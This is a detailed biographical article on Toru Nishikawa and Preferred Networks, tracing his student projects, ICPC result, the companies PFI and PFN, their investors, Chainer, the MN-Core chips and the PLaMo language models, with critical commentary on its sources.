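# Toru Nishikawa: from programming contests to Preferred Networks

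## What did Nishikawa study and build at the University of Tokyo?

Toru Nishikawa is a Japanese computer scientist and entrepreneur. In 2014, he and Daisuke Okanohara, whom he met in his first year at the University of Tokyo, co-founded Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that develops AI software and the processors to run it. Nishikawa was chief executive until November 2025 and has been chairman since, according to the biographies beside their *Co-Founders' Message* on the company's website. Okanohara is now chief executive.

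### From BASIC on paper to a hardware laboratory

Nishikawa was born in Tokyo in 1982 and learned to program before he had a computer. He told the story in *‘Unicorn’ president believes passion, obsession drive innovation* (2020), a conversation with the computer scientist Ikuo Takeuchi in METI Journal, the online magazine of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Around fourth grade, at nine or ten, he picked up his father's introductory book on BASIC, a programming language for beginners. His parents would not buy him a PC, so he worked through source code on paper. Once he had his own computer, he spent days programming it. He later began to wonder how the computer itself worked, and his interest moved towards networks and hardware.

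For graduate school, Nishikawa says he "didn't think twice" about joining the laboratory of Kei Hiraki, a professor at the university's Graduate School of Information Science and Technology. In those years he had IBM and Intel in mind as employers.

Hiraki worked on very fast computers. In September 2005 he presented the university's plans for a machine called GRAPE-DR. His slides, *専用機の性能を持つ汎用超並列計算機へ* ("Towards a general-purpose massively parallel computer with the performance of a dedicated machine") (Hiraki, 2005), open by comparing a dedicated machine, which can do only one job, with a general-purpose one. The dedicated machine was GRAPE-6, an earlier computer for astronomical simulation, which filled 4 racks and cost 500 million yen. The Earth Simulator, Japan's general-purpose supercomputer, took the equivalent of 770 racks and cost 40 billion yen. GRAPE-6 was still faster on real work,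 at 35.3 trillion operations per second against 26.6 trillion, though it was simulating stars and the Earth Simulator was simulating the global atmosphere.

GRAPE-DR was meant to keep most of the efficiency of the older GRAPE machines, whose fixed circuits could only compute gravity, while being programmable for other work. Koike, Fujino and colleagues report in *超並列準汎用計算機GRAPE-DR による重力多体問題シミュレーションおよびLU 分解* that each chip had 512 programmable arithmetic units, and that the chips sat on accelerator boards in ordinary PCs. Hiraki co-wrote that report and Nishikawa did not, so it is evidence of the laboratory's interests but offers little evidence of Nishikawa's part in them. Hiraki kept advising his former student's company about processor boards, and later said he wanted to develop a supercomputer with it. By April 2020 he was working there full time, and the company had its own AI processor,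 MN-Core.

What Nishikawa wrote his master's thesis about is less clear. Neither the interview nor the company's biographies give a topic.

### HDML, a shorter way to describe a circuit

Alongside his studies, Nishikawa built a programming language for designing hardware, which is better documented. MITOU, a government programme that backs software projects by promising individuals, funded the work. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) runs MITOU for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The programme started in 2000 and had supported about 1,700 people by 2020, according to METI Journal's *AI startup co-founder, expert discuss 20 years of MITOU Program* (2020).

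Nishikawa developed a hardware description language called HDML with Shun Sakuraba. Their project poster on IPA's website, *抽象度の高いハードウェア記述言語* ("A hardware description language with a high level of abstraction"), lists Nishikawa as lead developer and Sakuraba as co-developer, and dates the project to fiscal 2005 (April 2005 to March 2006).

A hardware description language looks like a programming language, but it describes the parts of a circuit, which all operate at the same time, rather than instructions for a processor to carry out in order. Other software turns the description into a chip design or a configuration for a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA). VHDL is one of the standard hardware description languages. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the US Department of Defense developed it in 1987 to replace the thick paper manuals that specified the custom chips in its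 equipment. Designers normally use VHDL at the register transfer level, where they specify which registers (small memories) the circuit contains and what moves between them at each tick of the clock.

Take a circuit that receives bits one at a time on a single wire and hands them on in groups of eight. At the register transfer level, the heart of it in VHDL could look like this:

```
if rising_edge(clk) then
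  shift <= shift(6 downto 0) & bit_in;
  count <= count + 1;
  ready <= '0';
  if count = 7 then
    word_out <= shift(6 downto 0) & bit_in;
    ready <= '1';
  end if;
end if;
```

At every tick the stored bits move up one place and the new bit fills the gap, while a counter keeps track of how many have come in. When the eighth arrives, the circuit copies the whole group to its output and raises a "ready" signal for one tick. The designer also has to declare each of these signals beforehand, with its width and direction, and say what happens on a reset. At a higher level of description, in a notation made up for this example (it is not HDML), the same circuit might be one line:

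```
word_out = group(8, bit_in)
```

Here the compiler has to work out that the circuit needs an eight-bit register and a counter, and how to connect them.

Nishikawa and Sakuraba had three complaints about existing languages. They wanted to turn a design into a pattern and reuse it, they wanted the tools to catch any bug visible from the text alone, and they were tired of carefully defining every signal. To address these complaints, they applied results from modern programming-language research to hardware. Software developers already had similar help from the ML family of languages, whose compilers infer the type of data each name refers to and reject programs in which the types clash. The "ML" in HDML may come from that family, although the poster does not explain the name.

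The poster compares the length of the VHDL and HDML code for two small circuits. A serial-to-parallel converter, like the one above, took 80 lines in VHDL and 10 in HDML. A parallel-to-serial converter took 63 and 11. The VHDL versions came from a published collection of sample code, and the counts exclude comment lines. The developers also confirmed that their circuits ran on real hardware, which matters because some descriptions work only in a simulator.

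HDML worked, and for these two circuits it cut the code to between a sixth and an eighth of its length. That doesn't show that engineers could design whole chips faster with it. Two converters are a small sample, and sample code in a book tends to be written out in full so that readers can follow it, which may exaggerate the savings. The developers argued that short code leaves less room for bugs, which is plausible, but the poster has no bug counts. It also has no comparison of the finished circuits' speed or size, and short code is of little use if the compiler turns it into a slow or bulky circuit.

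Each year, MITOU's managers named the best participants "super creators". In the programme's main track, they chose 12 people from the first half of fiscal 2005, when IPA accepted 36 of 220 applications, according to IPA's *2005 年度上期【未踏本体】「スーパークリエータ」*. They chose another 12 from the second half, when it accepted 41 of 236, according to IPA's *2005 年度下期【未踏本体】「スーパークリエータ」*. Nishikawa is on neither list. We can't conclude much from this, because the lists don't cover MITOU's youth track and the HDML poster does not say which track the project belonged to. Hardware projects could win, as the 2005 lists include Tsuyoshi Hamada and Naohito Nakasato, who used reprogrammable chips to speed up physics simulations. One manager, Hiroaki Kitano, praised another winner for sticking with hardware when people were drifting towards software.

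IPA's *CPU＋FPGAプラットフォームのための Rubyベースの開発環境*, the summary of a MITOU project from fiscal 2017, starts from much the same problem that HDML had addressed: designing circuits in a hardware description language costs more than developing software. It also notes that tools for generating circuits from high-level programs can hide the clock from the programmer, which makes it hard to adjust the timing when the circuit has to communicate with something outside it.

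### Joint 19th in San Antonio

On 12 April 2006, twelve days after fiscal 2005 ended, Nishikawa was in Texas for the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), then called the ACM-ICPC.

In the contest, three students from one university share a single computer for five hours and try to solve a set of problems by writing programs (UCT News, *UCT team at world competition*, 2006). So a good team has to decide early which problems look easy and who should type while the others think. Judges test each program when it is submitted. One of the 2006 problems, described in Worker's *ACM World Finals* (2006), asked for the maximum degree of separation in a network of people. The program had to find the shortest chain of acquaintances between every pair and report the longest of those chains. A member of the Simon Fraser University team in Canada solved it in 23 minutes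 and thought it the easiest of the set.

Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and total time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the time from the start of the contest until the judges accept the answer, plus 20 minutes for every wrong attempt. A team that solves one problem after 23 minutes, and a second after 100 minutes with one failed attempt, has a total of 143 minutes. Because the times add up, a total can easily exceed the 300 minutes of the contest.

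On 12 April 2006, 83 teams competed on ten problems. Saratov State University of Russia won by solving six in 917 minutes, ahead of Jagiellonian University in Krakow, which solved six in 1,258 minutes. CPHOF, an online archive of programming contest results, lists the University of Tokyo's team as "U Tokyo eXtreme GNC-4", with three problems solved in 396 minutes. That result puts the team 20th, although Nishikawa's biographies all give its place as 19th.

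Both are right. The ranking from ICPC (2006) uses time to separate only the top twelve teams. Below them, teams that solved the same number of problems share a place. Twenty teams solved three, so they all placed 19th, and the next place on the list is 39th.

| Team | Problems solved | Minutes | Rank in ICPC's list | Rank with ties split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saratov State University | 6 | 917 | 1 | 1 |
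| University of Science and Technology of China | 3 | 361 | 19 | 19 |
| University of Tokyo | 3 | 396 | 19 | 20 |
| Kyoto University | 3 | 600 | 19 | 31 |
| Simon Fraser University | 3 | 634 | 19 | 33 |
| University of Hong Kong | 3 | 764 | 19 | 38 |
| University of Cape Town | 2 | 314 | 39 | 51 |

Simon Fraser also correctly congratulated its team on 19th place, although 14 of the other teams that solved three problems, including Tokyo, were faster. (Worker's article also states that the Canadians answered ten questions, but that is the number the judges set, and the team solved three according to the standings.) "Joint 19th" is the fairest description of Tokyo's result, though it was the second fastest of the twenty tied teams and finished ahead of Kyoto, the only other Japanese team. Solving a fourth problem would have moved Tokyo up to 13th or better.

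The standings do not include team members' names, but there is no good reason to doubt that Nishikawa was on this team. The company's biographies credit him with the result. Takuya Akiba, then an engineer at Preferred Networks, also mentioned in an interview with Dentsu-ho, the magazine of the advertising group Dentsu, that Nishikawa had competed in the ICPC world finals. Tokyo had only one team there, and its rank matches the one he reports.

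### Master's degree or doctorate?

Nishikawa completed his master's degree in 2007, but a 2014 profile calls him a doctoral candidate.

The evidence suggests that the master's degree was his last. The founders' biographies, side by side on the company's website, list a 2010 doctorate in computer science for Okanohara and a 2007 master's for Nishikawa. The company would hardly mention one founder's doctorate and leave out the other's. Preferred Networks' *経営者略歴*, a Japanese summary of the founders' careers from July 2025, makes the same distinction. The World Economic Forum's *Toru Nishikawa* also lists nothing beyond the master's, but it adds little independent support because it shares the phrase "avid programmer since childhood" with the company's own biography and was probably taken from it.

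The 2014 profile does not strictly contradict any of this, since Nishikawa could have become a doctoral candidate after 2007 and left without finishing. Official biographies tend to omit such things. But none of these biographies mentions doctoral study, and by 2014 he had been running a company for eight years. A simpler explanation is that somebody misread a detail they all include, that he was a graduate student when he and Okanohara founded Preferred Infrastructure in 2006. He was still working towards his master's then.

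## How did a student company lead to Preferred Networks?

Nishikawa, Okanohara and other students founded Preferred Infrastructure (PFI) in March 2006, a month before the San Antonio finals. The business grew out of Okanohara's MITOU work rather than Nishikawa's. In Gakusei Shinbun's *Daisuke Okanohara, Co-founder and President & CEO, Preferred Networks, Inc* (2026), a student newspaper interview, Okanohara recalls that MITOU's youth track selected him three times and that his last project led to PFI's search engine business. Okanohara wanted to run an application on the search engine he had built, and Nishikawa helped him. Nishikawa told METI Journal that while working on it, they began to discuss building a more sophisticated engine and starting a business around it.

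### Six engineers

PFI had six founders. Nishikawa told METI Journal that some came from a programming contest team and others were friends from university. Histories of the company name four people. Nishikawa was president and Okanohara became vice-president. Kazuki Ota was chief technology officer and later co-founded the data company Treasure Data in Silicon Valley. Jiro Nishitoba, who studied at the same graduate school as Nishikawa, later co-founded the company that took over PFI's search business. Ota may have arrived a little after the others, since Nishikawa met him through MITOU and described him to METI Journal only as an early member who "worked for us".

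At first Nishikawa was supposed to handle business strategy and Okanohara research. This arrangement did not last, partly because Nishikawa does not much enjoy designing business plans. He told METI Journal that he relies on Okanohara for many business matters because Okanohara is good with figures.

Nishikawa started a company partly because he had seen, in a part-time job at a biotechnology startup, that a small team could work on what it liked, in the way it liked. He also thought that he and his programming friends would do better together than on separate projects. Many of his friends took jobs at Google, but building his own company appealed to him more, he said in *Japanese big data startup could be worth $200M* (2014), a profile of the company. Okanohara interned at Google's headquarters for a month or two and brought Google's way of developing products back to PFI.

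The profile should be read with some caution. It survives as a repost that a marketing blog put up on 1 July 2014 without naming the original publisher. It is also the article that calls Nishikawa a doctoral candidate, and it gives two founding years for PFI, 2006 in one paragraph and 2008 in another. The second date may come from PFI's change from a limited company to a joint-stock company on 15 January 2008, but the profile does not mention the change, so 2008 could equally be a slip. Either way, the business started in 2006. Nishikawa dated its founding to March of that year in his slides *ビッグデータ処理技術の進化と、エッジヘビーコンピューティング* ("Advances in big data processing, and edge-heavy computing"), which are on the communications ministry's website. He gave 2006 again in his comment on becoming chairman, which Preferred Networks published.

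All the founders were engineers, and Nishikawa admits they had no idea how to make money or even set up a company. He also had little funding. MITOU put them in touch with advisers on law, finance and intellectual property, and one accounting firm from those days was still working for Nishikawa and Okanohara in 2020.

### Search software for newspapers

PFI's first big success was Sedue, a full-text search engine, which searched whole documents and not just their titles or keywords. An engine like this normally builds an index in advance, like the one at the back of a book, that lists where each word occurs. This is harder in Japanese, which has no spaces between words. If a program only compares characters, a search for 京都 (Kyoto) also finds 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis), because the second name contains the first. Splitting sentences into words is one task of natural language processing, which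 was PFI's speciality.

Media companies ran Sedue on their own servers and used it both to search for articles and to recommend them to readers. Readers who found more to read stayed longer and saw more advertising. The 2014 profile also presents the technology as a way for machines to understand language as people do. Its example is a sentence about giving monkeys bananas "because they were hungry", where "they" means the monkeys but would mean the bananas if the last word were "over-ripe". The profile gives no evidence that Sedue could work out what a pronoun refers to, and a search engine can recommend newspaper articles without doing so.

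In its first years, PFI relied mainly on government projects for income, and the founders gave up sleep and weekends to keep it going. According to the profile, the 2008 financial crisis might have put PFI out of business if it had not won a contract with the Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers. The contract brought in money and made PFI look like a serious supplier. Without the company's accounts or the value of the contract, it is hard to judge how close PFI came to failing.

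Other customers followed. In July 2008 PFI supplied the web company Hatena with a feature that showed related entries in its bookmarking service, and in 2010 the library information service Webcat Plus adopted Sedue. By 2014 the clients also included the magazine Nikkei Business, the public broadcaster NHK and NTT Communications, part of Japan's largest telecommunications group. PFI appealed to customers partly because it would install and maintain the software itself.

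### Jubatus and learning from a stream

PFI expanded beyond search by working with the telecommunications group NTT. In October 2011 the two released Jubatus, open-source software for analysing large amounts of data as it arrives.

Most tools for very large data sets worked in batches. Hadoop, the best known, stored data across many machines and processed them at intervals, so new data had to wait for the next run. Suppose a bank updates its fraud detector every night at 2 a.m. If thieves start using a new trick at 3 a.m., the detector cannot learn from it for another 23 hours. Jubatus could adjust the detector after each payment. The uses the partners had in mind included fraud detection, market forecasts and social media analysis, according to NTT's *Leading Development of Scalable Distributed Computing Framework for Real-Time Analysis* (2011).

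A running average shows the principle. To average a million payments in a batch, the bank has to keep them all and add them up. On a stream, it needs only the average so far, *m*, and the number of payments, *n*. When a new payment *x* comes in,

new average = *m* + (*x* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

and the program can then discard the payment. If three payments averaged 100 yen and the fourth is 140, the new average is 100 + 40/4, or 110. The first version of Jubatus used the same approach for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories and changes slightly with every example.

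Spreading this over many servers was harder. If each server learned only from its own share of the data, their models would diverge, but exchanging results after every item would slow them all down. The developers let each server learn on its own and exchange only the changes to its model, at intervals. For example, if one server has found 30 frauds in 1,000 payments and another has found 10 in 1,000, their estimates of the fraud rate are 3% and 1% until the next exchange, when both become 2%. This makes the system faster but somewhat less consistent, so it suits spotting trends but not tasks where all the servers must give the same answer at the same moment.

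In his slides, Nishikawa presented Jubatus as a tool for learning from data streams on many machines, which no existing tool did. WEKA and SVM light learned in batches on one machine, Mahout learned in batches on many, and a library that Okanohara had written in 2008 learned from a stream on one machine. "We were not trying to satisfy a need," Nishikawa says in the 2014 profile. The idea of large-scale real-time analysis had simply appealed to them.

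Jubatus still attracted customers. From December 2012, NTT Data used it in a service that delivered Twitter data, and in June 2013 PFI built it into a new product, Sedue for Big Data. By the end of 2013, enough businesses had asked for help that the partners set up paid support, as NTT's *Establishment of Commercial Support System for Big Data Realtime Analysis* (2013) explains. They aimed for 300 million yen in sales over the first three years, a small sum for a group of NTT's size.

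### What was PFI worth?

By mid-2014 PFI had about thirty staff, all but four of them engineers, and had never taken outside funding. Nishikawa estimated that investors would have to value it at 150 to 200 million dollars, though none had done so. He compared PFI with DeepMind, the British AI company that Google had recently bought for a reported 500 million dollars. The comparison is generous, since PFI mostly sold search software, but Google had paid far more for DeepMind's researchers and their prospects than for any product.

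Nishikawa preferred a stock market listing to finding a buyer, and he could imagine the company growing to 100 people and selling abroad. Two employees were already in Silicon Valley. Okanohara sounded more open to raising money, and pointed to growing interest in the "internet of things" (IoT), the spread of network connections to machines, cameras and sensors.

The profile does not mention that the two had already incorporated another company for exactly that market.

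### Why they set up a second company

They incorporated Preferred Networks (PFN) on 26 March 2014 and announced it on 1 October. The directors were Nishikawa, Okanohara and Junichi Hasegawa, with Nishikawa as president.

In its announcement, Preferred Networks (2014) said the internet of things would produce too much data to collect in the cloud (large central data centres) and too many kinds of data for people to process by hand. PFN's answer to the first problem was edge-heavy computing, which does much of the work near the devices that produce the data. For example, a shop camera could count customers itself and send head office a number instead of hours of video.

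The idea was older than the company. Okanohara and Hiroshi Maruyama gave a talk on "edge-heavy data" in 2012, and Nishikawa cites it in his slides. The idea also followed from Jubatus, whose servers already shared changes to their models instead of raw data. With edge-heavy computing, the machines doing the learning could be far apart, and some could be in cameras or cars. Hitachi (2017), a later investor, described a system in which the cloud, network equipment and edge devices share the processing.

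Nishikawa supported the argument with a calculation. He imagined a cloud of 300,000 computers, each with 2 terabytes of disk space, that keeps three copies of everything in case a disk fails. It could hold 300,000 × 2 / 3 = 200,000 terabytes, or 200 petabytes. By his figures, surveillance cameras and smartphones in Japan produced 1,000 petabytes a year, enough to fill that cloud in about ten weeks. He put one camera's output at 100 terabytes a year, so 2,000 cameras would fill it in a year.

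These numbers make the problem look worse than it was, because few people want to keep every second of surveillance video and disks keep getting bigger. The limits on moving data are a better reason for working at the edge. NTT expected traffic to the cloud to clog networks and make real-time analysis impossible, and a self-driving car can't wait for a distant computer to detect a pedestrian. Nishikawa also argued that gathering data in one place can run into legal and political obstacles, and he worried that Japan would fall behind other countries while it tried to remove them.

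PFN's answer to the second problem, the variety of data, was deep learning. In earlier machine learning, experts had to choose which features of an image or a sound a program should use, and they had to do this again for each field. A deep learning system learns the features from the raw data. In Nishikawa's slides, the error rate for detecting a person on camera fell from 40% to 19% between February and May 2014, and the error rate for recognising a raised hand fell from 19% to 2%. He does not describe the test images, so the figures help explain his enthusiasm but are weaker evidence of how well the system would work in a real shop.

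The founders have explained the new company differently. In his 2026 account, Okanohara puts deep learning first. He says that after its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, he and Nishikawa decided to devote themselves to it entirely and split off the search business. Nishikawa said in 2020 that they wanted to use their real-time machine learning for the internet of things. His explanation is closer to the 2014 announcement, which lists deep learning fourth among five technologies. Okanohara may be giving deep learning more weight in hindsight, but it was already important in 2014. An October headline that year from the publisher of Nikkei Computer, listed in Preferred Networks' *PFN Media Coverage*, describes PFN as a specialist in deep learning. Nishikawa recalls that Okanohara looked at neural networks first, and that "maybe" he himself was the first to suggest moving away from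 older methods.

PFI kept its language research and continued to develop and sell Sedue for Big Data. The licence for Jubatus moved to PFN, which planned to adapt it to the internet of things.

### NTT buys a stake

PFN also sought investors, whereas PFI had operated without them. It targeted seven markets, including cars, manufacturing, retail and healthcare, and planned to develop products with established companies in each. It wanted some of those companies as shareholders to speed up development and help it enter their markets.

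The announcement does not explain why PFI had managed without such help, but the two businesses had different needs. A newspaper that bought Sedue already had its articles in digital form, so PFI could install the software and charge for it. To work on cars or factory machines, PFN needed access to the machines and their data, and it might have nothing to sell for years. Okanohara similarly says that using AI in the physical world takes enormous time and money.

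NTT, PFI's partner on Jubatus since 2011, was the first to invest in PFN. On 1 October 2014, the day PFN announced its existence and a joint research project with Toyota, PFN agreed to sell NTT new shares for about 200 million yen. The stake was less than 10%, and NTT expected to receive the shares on 8 October (NTT, 2014). The two companies planned to combine NTT's knowledge of distributed processing and network security with PFN's machine learning.

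Tech in Asia's *How big is a zettabyte* (2014) converted the investment to 1.9 million dollars and noted that it was PFN's first outside money. NTT received less than a tenth of the shares, so the price valued PFN at more than 19 million dollars. The exact valuation is unclear because NTT did not publish the size of its stake. It would have matched even the lower end of the valuation Nishikawa had claimed for PFI that summer only if NTT's stake in PFN was about 1.3%.

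In October 2016, PFI handed the Sedue business over to Retrieva, a language software company that Nishitoba and PFI manager Kazuya Kawahara had founded that year, according to *Retrieva, Inc*, a page by UTEC, one of Retrieva's investors.

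## What did he decide as chief executive, and how did it turn out?

After NTT invested 200 million yen, Nishikawa raised much more over the next five years by selling shares to nine other companies. Most of them had machines, laboratories or customers that PFN wanted to work with.

### Money from Fanuc and Toyota

The first was Fanuc, the world's largest maker of industrial robots. Its chairman, Yoshiharu Inaba, met Nishikawa and Okanohara in early 2015 and made up his mind within an hour, according to IndustryWeek's *This $2 Billion AI Startup Aims to Teach Factory Robots to Think* (2018), a republished Bloomberg article. Besides money, he gave them data from thousands of robots on his factory lines. The data may have been worth more than the money, because Google and Facebook had plenty of text and photographs to learn from but didn't have data from Fanuc's factories.

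Toyota, which had been doing joint research with PFN since October 2014, followed with an investment in December 2015. It wanted help with automated driving and other car technology (Toyota, 2015). Toyota invested again in August 2017 and became the largest outside shareholder. PFN planned to spend the new money on computers and hiring (Preferred Networks, 2017). In December 2017, five companies invested about 500 million yen each (Preferred Networks, 2017).

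| Date | Investor | Amount (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Fanuc | 900 million |
| December 2015 | Toyota | 1 billion |
| August 2017 | Toyota | 10.5 billion |
| December 2017 | Fanuc, Hitachi, Hakuhodo DY, Mizuho Bank, Mitsui & Co. | about 500 million each |
| August 2018 | Chugai Pharmaceutical | 700 million |
| August 2018 | Tokyo Electron | 200 million |
| June 2019 | JXTG (now Eneos) | about 1 billion |

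Toyota supplied about two-thirds of this money. In *Japanese unicorn promises 'robots for everyone' in 5 years*, a Nikkei Asian Review interview from about late 2018, Nishikawa said he liked such investors because they were "more interested in long-term growth of the company than short-term returns". He and Okanohara still owned more than half of PFN then, so the investors could not have forced them to hurry.

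The early joint work made good demonstrations. At a Las Vegas trade show in 2016, half a dozen toy Priuses could barely move without colliding at first, but after two hours of trial and error they were driving smoothly round an obstacle course. They learned faster because they shared their experience over a network. A few months later PFN showed Fanuc robots learning to pick items out of a tangled heap, a task that might take an engineer several days to program. One robot could learn it overnight, and eight working together needed an hour. If a night is about eight hours, eight robots learned about eight times as fast as one, so the figures don't support IndustryWeek's expectation of "exponentially faster" learning with thousands of robots.

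Products took longer, and in July 2020, almost six years into the Toyota project, Nishikawa told a reporter, "I doubt if we can realize a perfect self-driving system in five years." He said working with large companies helped long-term research but had slowed PFN down too much to deliver cutting-edge technology. The article survives as S&T Office Tokyo's *Japan AI unicorn Preferred Networks seeks greener pastures*. PFN later concentrated on lorries through T2, a joint venture with Mitsui. Okanohara explained in 2025 that ordinary cars would be "extremely difficult" because so many companies were already competing in that market.

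Nishikawa had also promised an affordable all-purpose household robot within five years that would help make dinner, carry dishes to the sink and tidy up. In October 2018, PFN had a prototype that could recognise 300 household objects and put away toys and clothes. Toyota agreed in 2019 to develop service robots with PFN on Toyota's robot platform (Toyota, 2019). Kachaka, a small robot that carries a shelf from room to room, went on sale in May 2023, within the five years, but it does far less than he had described.

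The clearest success came from working with Eneos, the oil company. In January 2023 an AI system the two companies had developed together took over continuously running a butadiene extraction unit at Eneos's Kawasaki refinery. Butadiene is an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The system reads 363 sensors and controls nine valves. In May 2024 a second system began running a crude oil unit with 930 sensors and 13 valves. The two companies also own the business behind Matlantis, an online service that simulates materials atom by atom. More than 100 companies and organisations use it, according to Preferred Networks' corporate factbook (2024), which the company has since updated.

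### Chainer and the move to PyTorch

PFN released Chainer, its free software for building neural networks, in June 2015. The idea seems to have come from an engineer, Seiya Tokui, rather than from a business plan by Nishikawa. Tokui recalls on his blog, in *Looking Back on Chainer* (beam2d, 2019), that he had started writing a framework before he knew it, and that existing Python tools made it easy to begin.

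Chainer's main innovation was an approach called define-by-run. To train a neural network, the software has to work out how each of the network's adjustable numbers affected the error in its answer, and for that it needs a map of all the calculations. Earlier frameworks such as Theano made the programmer draw up the whole map before any data went in. Chainer drew it while the program was running. Here is a simplified example of a network that reads a sentence word by word:

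```
state = start
for word in sentence:
    state = update(state, word)
error = compare(state, correct_answer)
error.backward()
```

The loop runs once for each word in the sentence, and Chainer records an update each time, so a ten-word sentence produces ten updates. The last line goes back through that record to calculate how to change the network. The older frameworks required special commands for a loop like this, and an error could appear far from the line that caused it. Chainer let the programmer write an ordinary Python loop and stop it partway through to look at the numbers.

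Chainer was also fast on large machines. In November 2017 PFN used it to train a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 minutes. The training ran on 1,024 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for AI), and PFN announced the time as a world record.

Many users still chose PyTorch, a framework developed largely at Facebook that built networks in the same define-by-run way as Chainer. By late 2019, nearly 70% of the papers that cited a framework at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used PyTorch, according to PyTorch (2019). On 5 December 2019, Preferred Networks (2019) announced that it would gradually move its own research to PyTorch and only maintain Chainer from then on.

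Nishikawa called this an important decision and said he firmly believed in taking part in PyTorch's development. Synced (2019), an AI news site, explained that the frameworks had matured and PFN did not want to keep making small changes just to be different. This seems right, because by then PFN's engineers would have had to keep up with Facebook's and Google's on software that PFN gave away, while its customers were paying to make robots and refineries work better. The main thing PFN lost was influence, since a company whose framework everyone uses has a say in how the whole field works. Chainer's last release was in January 2022.

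### Why build a chip?

Nishikawa stopped competing on frameworks but kept competing on hardware, which costs much more. In 2018 he said with a laugh that people kept proposing a beautiful new office, but that if he was going to spend the money, "I'd rather buy more computing clusters." In 2020 he explained that great software needs high-performance hardware.

PFN's own work needed a lot of computing. PFN trained Matlantis on simulations of more than 59 million atomic structures, which would have taken one GPU 2,264 years and 1,024 GPUs more than two years. PFN used a government supercomputer as well as its own.

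PFN's first supercomputer, which used GPUs, started up in September 2017. By then the company had been developing its own processor with Kobe University for a year. It unveiled the processor, MN-Core, in December 2018, and MN-3, the first supercomputer built on it, began operating in May 2020.

A specialised chip can do more calculations per watt because it spends less energy on everything else. In an ordinary processor, much of the circuitry doesn't calculate anything. It decides which instruction comes next, guesses which data the program will want soon and directs traffic between parts of the chip. Suppose that a multiplication uses 1 unit of energy and all this management uses 4. Then 100 units of energy pay for 20 multiplications. If a simpler design cuts the management to 1 unit, the same energy pays for 50. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

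MN-Core's designers moved this management into software. Before a program starts, a compiler works out where each number must be at each moment, and the chip follows that timetable. That leaves more room for arithmetic units. It works for neural networks because they do much the same multiplications whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry. It would work badly for a web browser, whose next task depends on what the user clicks. The chip also depends heavily on its compiler, as Nishikawa's student language HDML did.

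MN-3 came first in the Green500 three times:

| Green500 list | Rank | Billion calculations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 | 21.11 |
| November 2020 | 2 | 26.04 |
| June 2021 | 1 | 29.70 |
| November 2021 | 1 | 39.38 |

The machine used first-generation MN-Core chips throughout, so most of the 87% improvement must have come from better software and tuning. Yusuke Doi, PFN's head of computing, wrote in *A Sense of Systems and the Power of Teamwork* (2021) that MN-Core beat chips made with newer manufacturing technology, so good design had made up for being a generation behind in manufacturing.

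However, the Green500 test involves solving a huge set of equations at high precision, while AI mostly uses lower-precision numbers, so it is a fair test of the hardware but a poor guide to how well the chip trains a neural network. For its own AI work, PFN claims in an advertisement that Matlantis runs more than five times as fast on MN-Core chips as on a GPU (Preferred Networks, 2024). The comparison is hard to judge because the advertisement doesn't name the GPU, and PFN's engineers know these programs thoroughly. Outside developers would have to get similar results with software written for Nvidia's chips.

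In a 2025 CNBC interview republished by NBC San Diego, Nishikawa acknowledged Nvidia's success but said its design was not yet "optimal" for generative AI, and that PFN was working on more advanced processors. He seems to have been thinking of the limits of memory speed, the problem behind a research project he led with funding from Japan's Ministry of Defence from fiscal 2024. According to an interim review for the ministry, the project is based on the premise that processors can now calculate much faster than memory can supply them with data, especially when they run language models.

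A model with 31 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 62 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of that to produce each word. If the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most about 16 words a second for one user, however fast the processor calculates. The plan in Nishikawa's project was to stack memory on top of the processor, so that data would travel a shorter distance over many more connections. PFN's next chip, MN-Core L1000, follows the same principle, and the company hopes it will run language models up to ten times as fast as conventional processors. The chip was still in development when Nishikawa stepped down. PFN's factbook gives its launch date as 2027 in the roadmap and 2026 on another page.

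### PLaMo and computing for hire

PFN published its first large language model, PLaMo-13B, in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT. It released a small version for phones and other devices in August 2024 and the commercial model, PLaMo Prime, at the end of that year. PFN trained the models from scratch, which costs more than adapting another company's model but avoids that company's licence terms. Customers can run PLaMo on their own premises, as newspapers once did with Sedue.

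According to the company's factbook, PLaMo Prime scored higher than GPT-4 on a common set of Japanese tests. This was a good result for a company of about 350 people, but GPT-4 was more than a year and a half old when PLaMo Prime went on sale, so beating it did not put PLaMo Prime level with the best models of the time.

For PLaMo 2, the next generation, PFN wanted small models to match models up to ten times their size, according to a project summary from NEDO, the state agency that backed the work. PFN's engineers trained a model with 31 billion parameters, cut it down to 8 billion by removing parts of the network, and then trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. They also used language models to write much of the training data. The NEDO summary mentions sales through an online interface and custom development, but many of the projects were still trials.

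PFN began renting out its hardware in October 2024. Customers could rent a server with eight second-generation MN-Core 2 chips for 1.7 million yen a month plus a basic fee of 10,000 yen. At that price, PFN would have to keep about 49 servers rented all year to earn 1 billion yen in revenue.

To expand this business, PFN set up a joint venture called Preferred Computing Infrastructure in January 2025. PFN took 51%, the trading company Mitsubishi Corporation 39% and the internet company IIJ 10%, with 300 million yen in capital. PFN would supply the chips, Mitsubishi would handle strategy and marketing, and IIJ would run the cloud system and the data centre. IIJ (2024) described electricity use and waste heat as the biggest obstacles to more AI computing, which is the argument for a chip that does more computing per watt. IIJ and PFN had already worked together on a state-funded project on water-cooled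 servers and dense data centres, which IIJ (2023) announced.

The venture planned to start business in early 2026, after Nishikawa's time as chief executive, so it offers little evidence of how well he chose. The division of labour was sensible, though, because PFN had never run a large public cloud and IIJ had about 15,000 corporate customers.

### Did it make money?

In the year to January 2021, PFN had revenue of 8.5 billion yen, an operating loss of 1.0 billion and a net loss of 1.2 billion. It had 17.2 billion yen in equity, enough to cover 14 years of net losses of that size.

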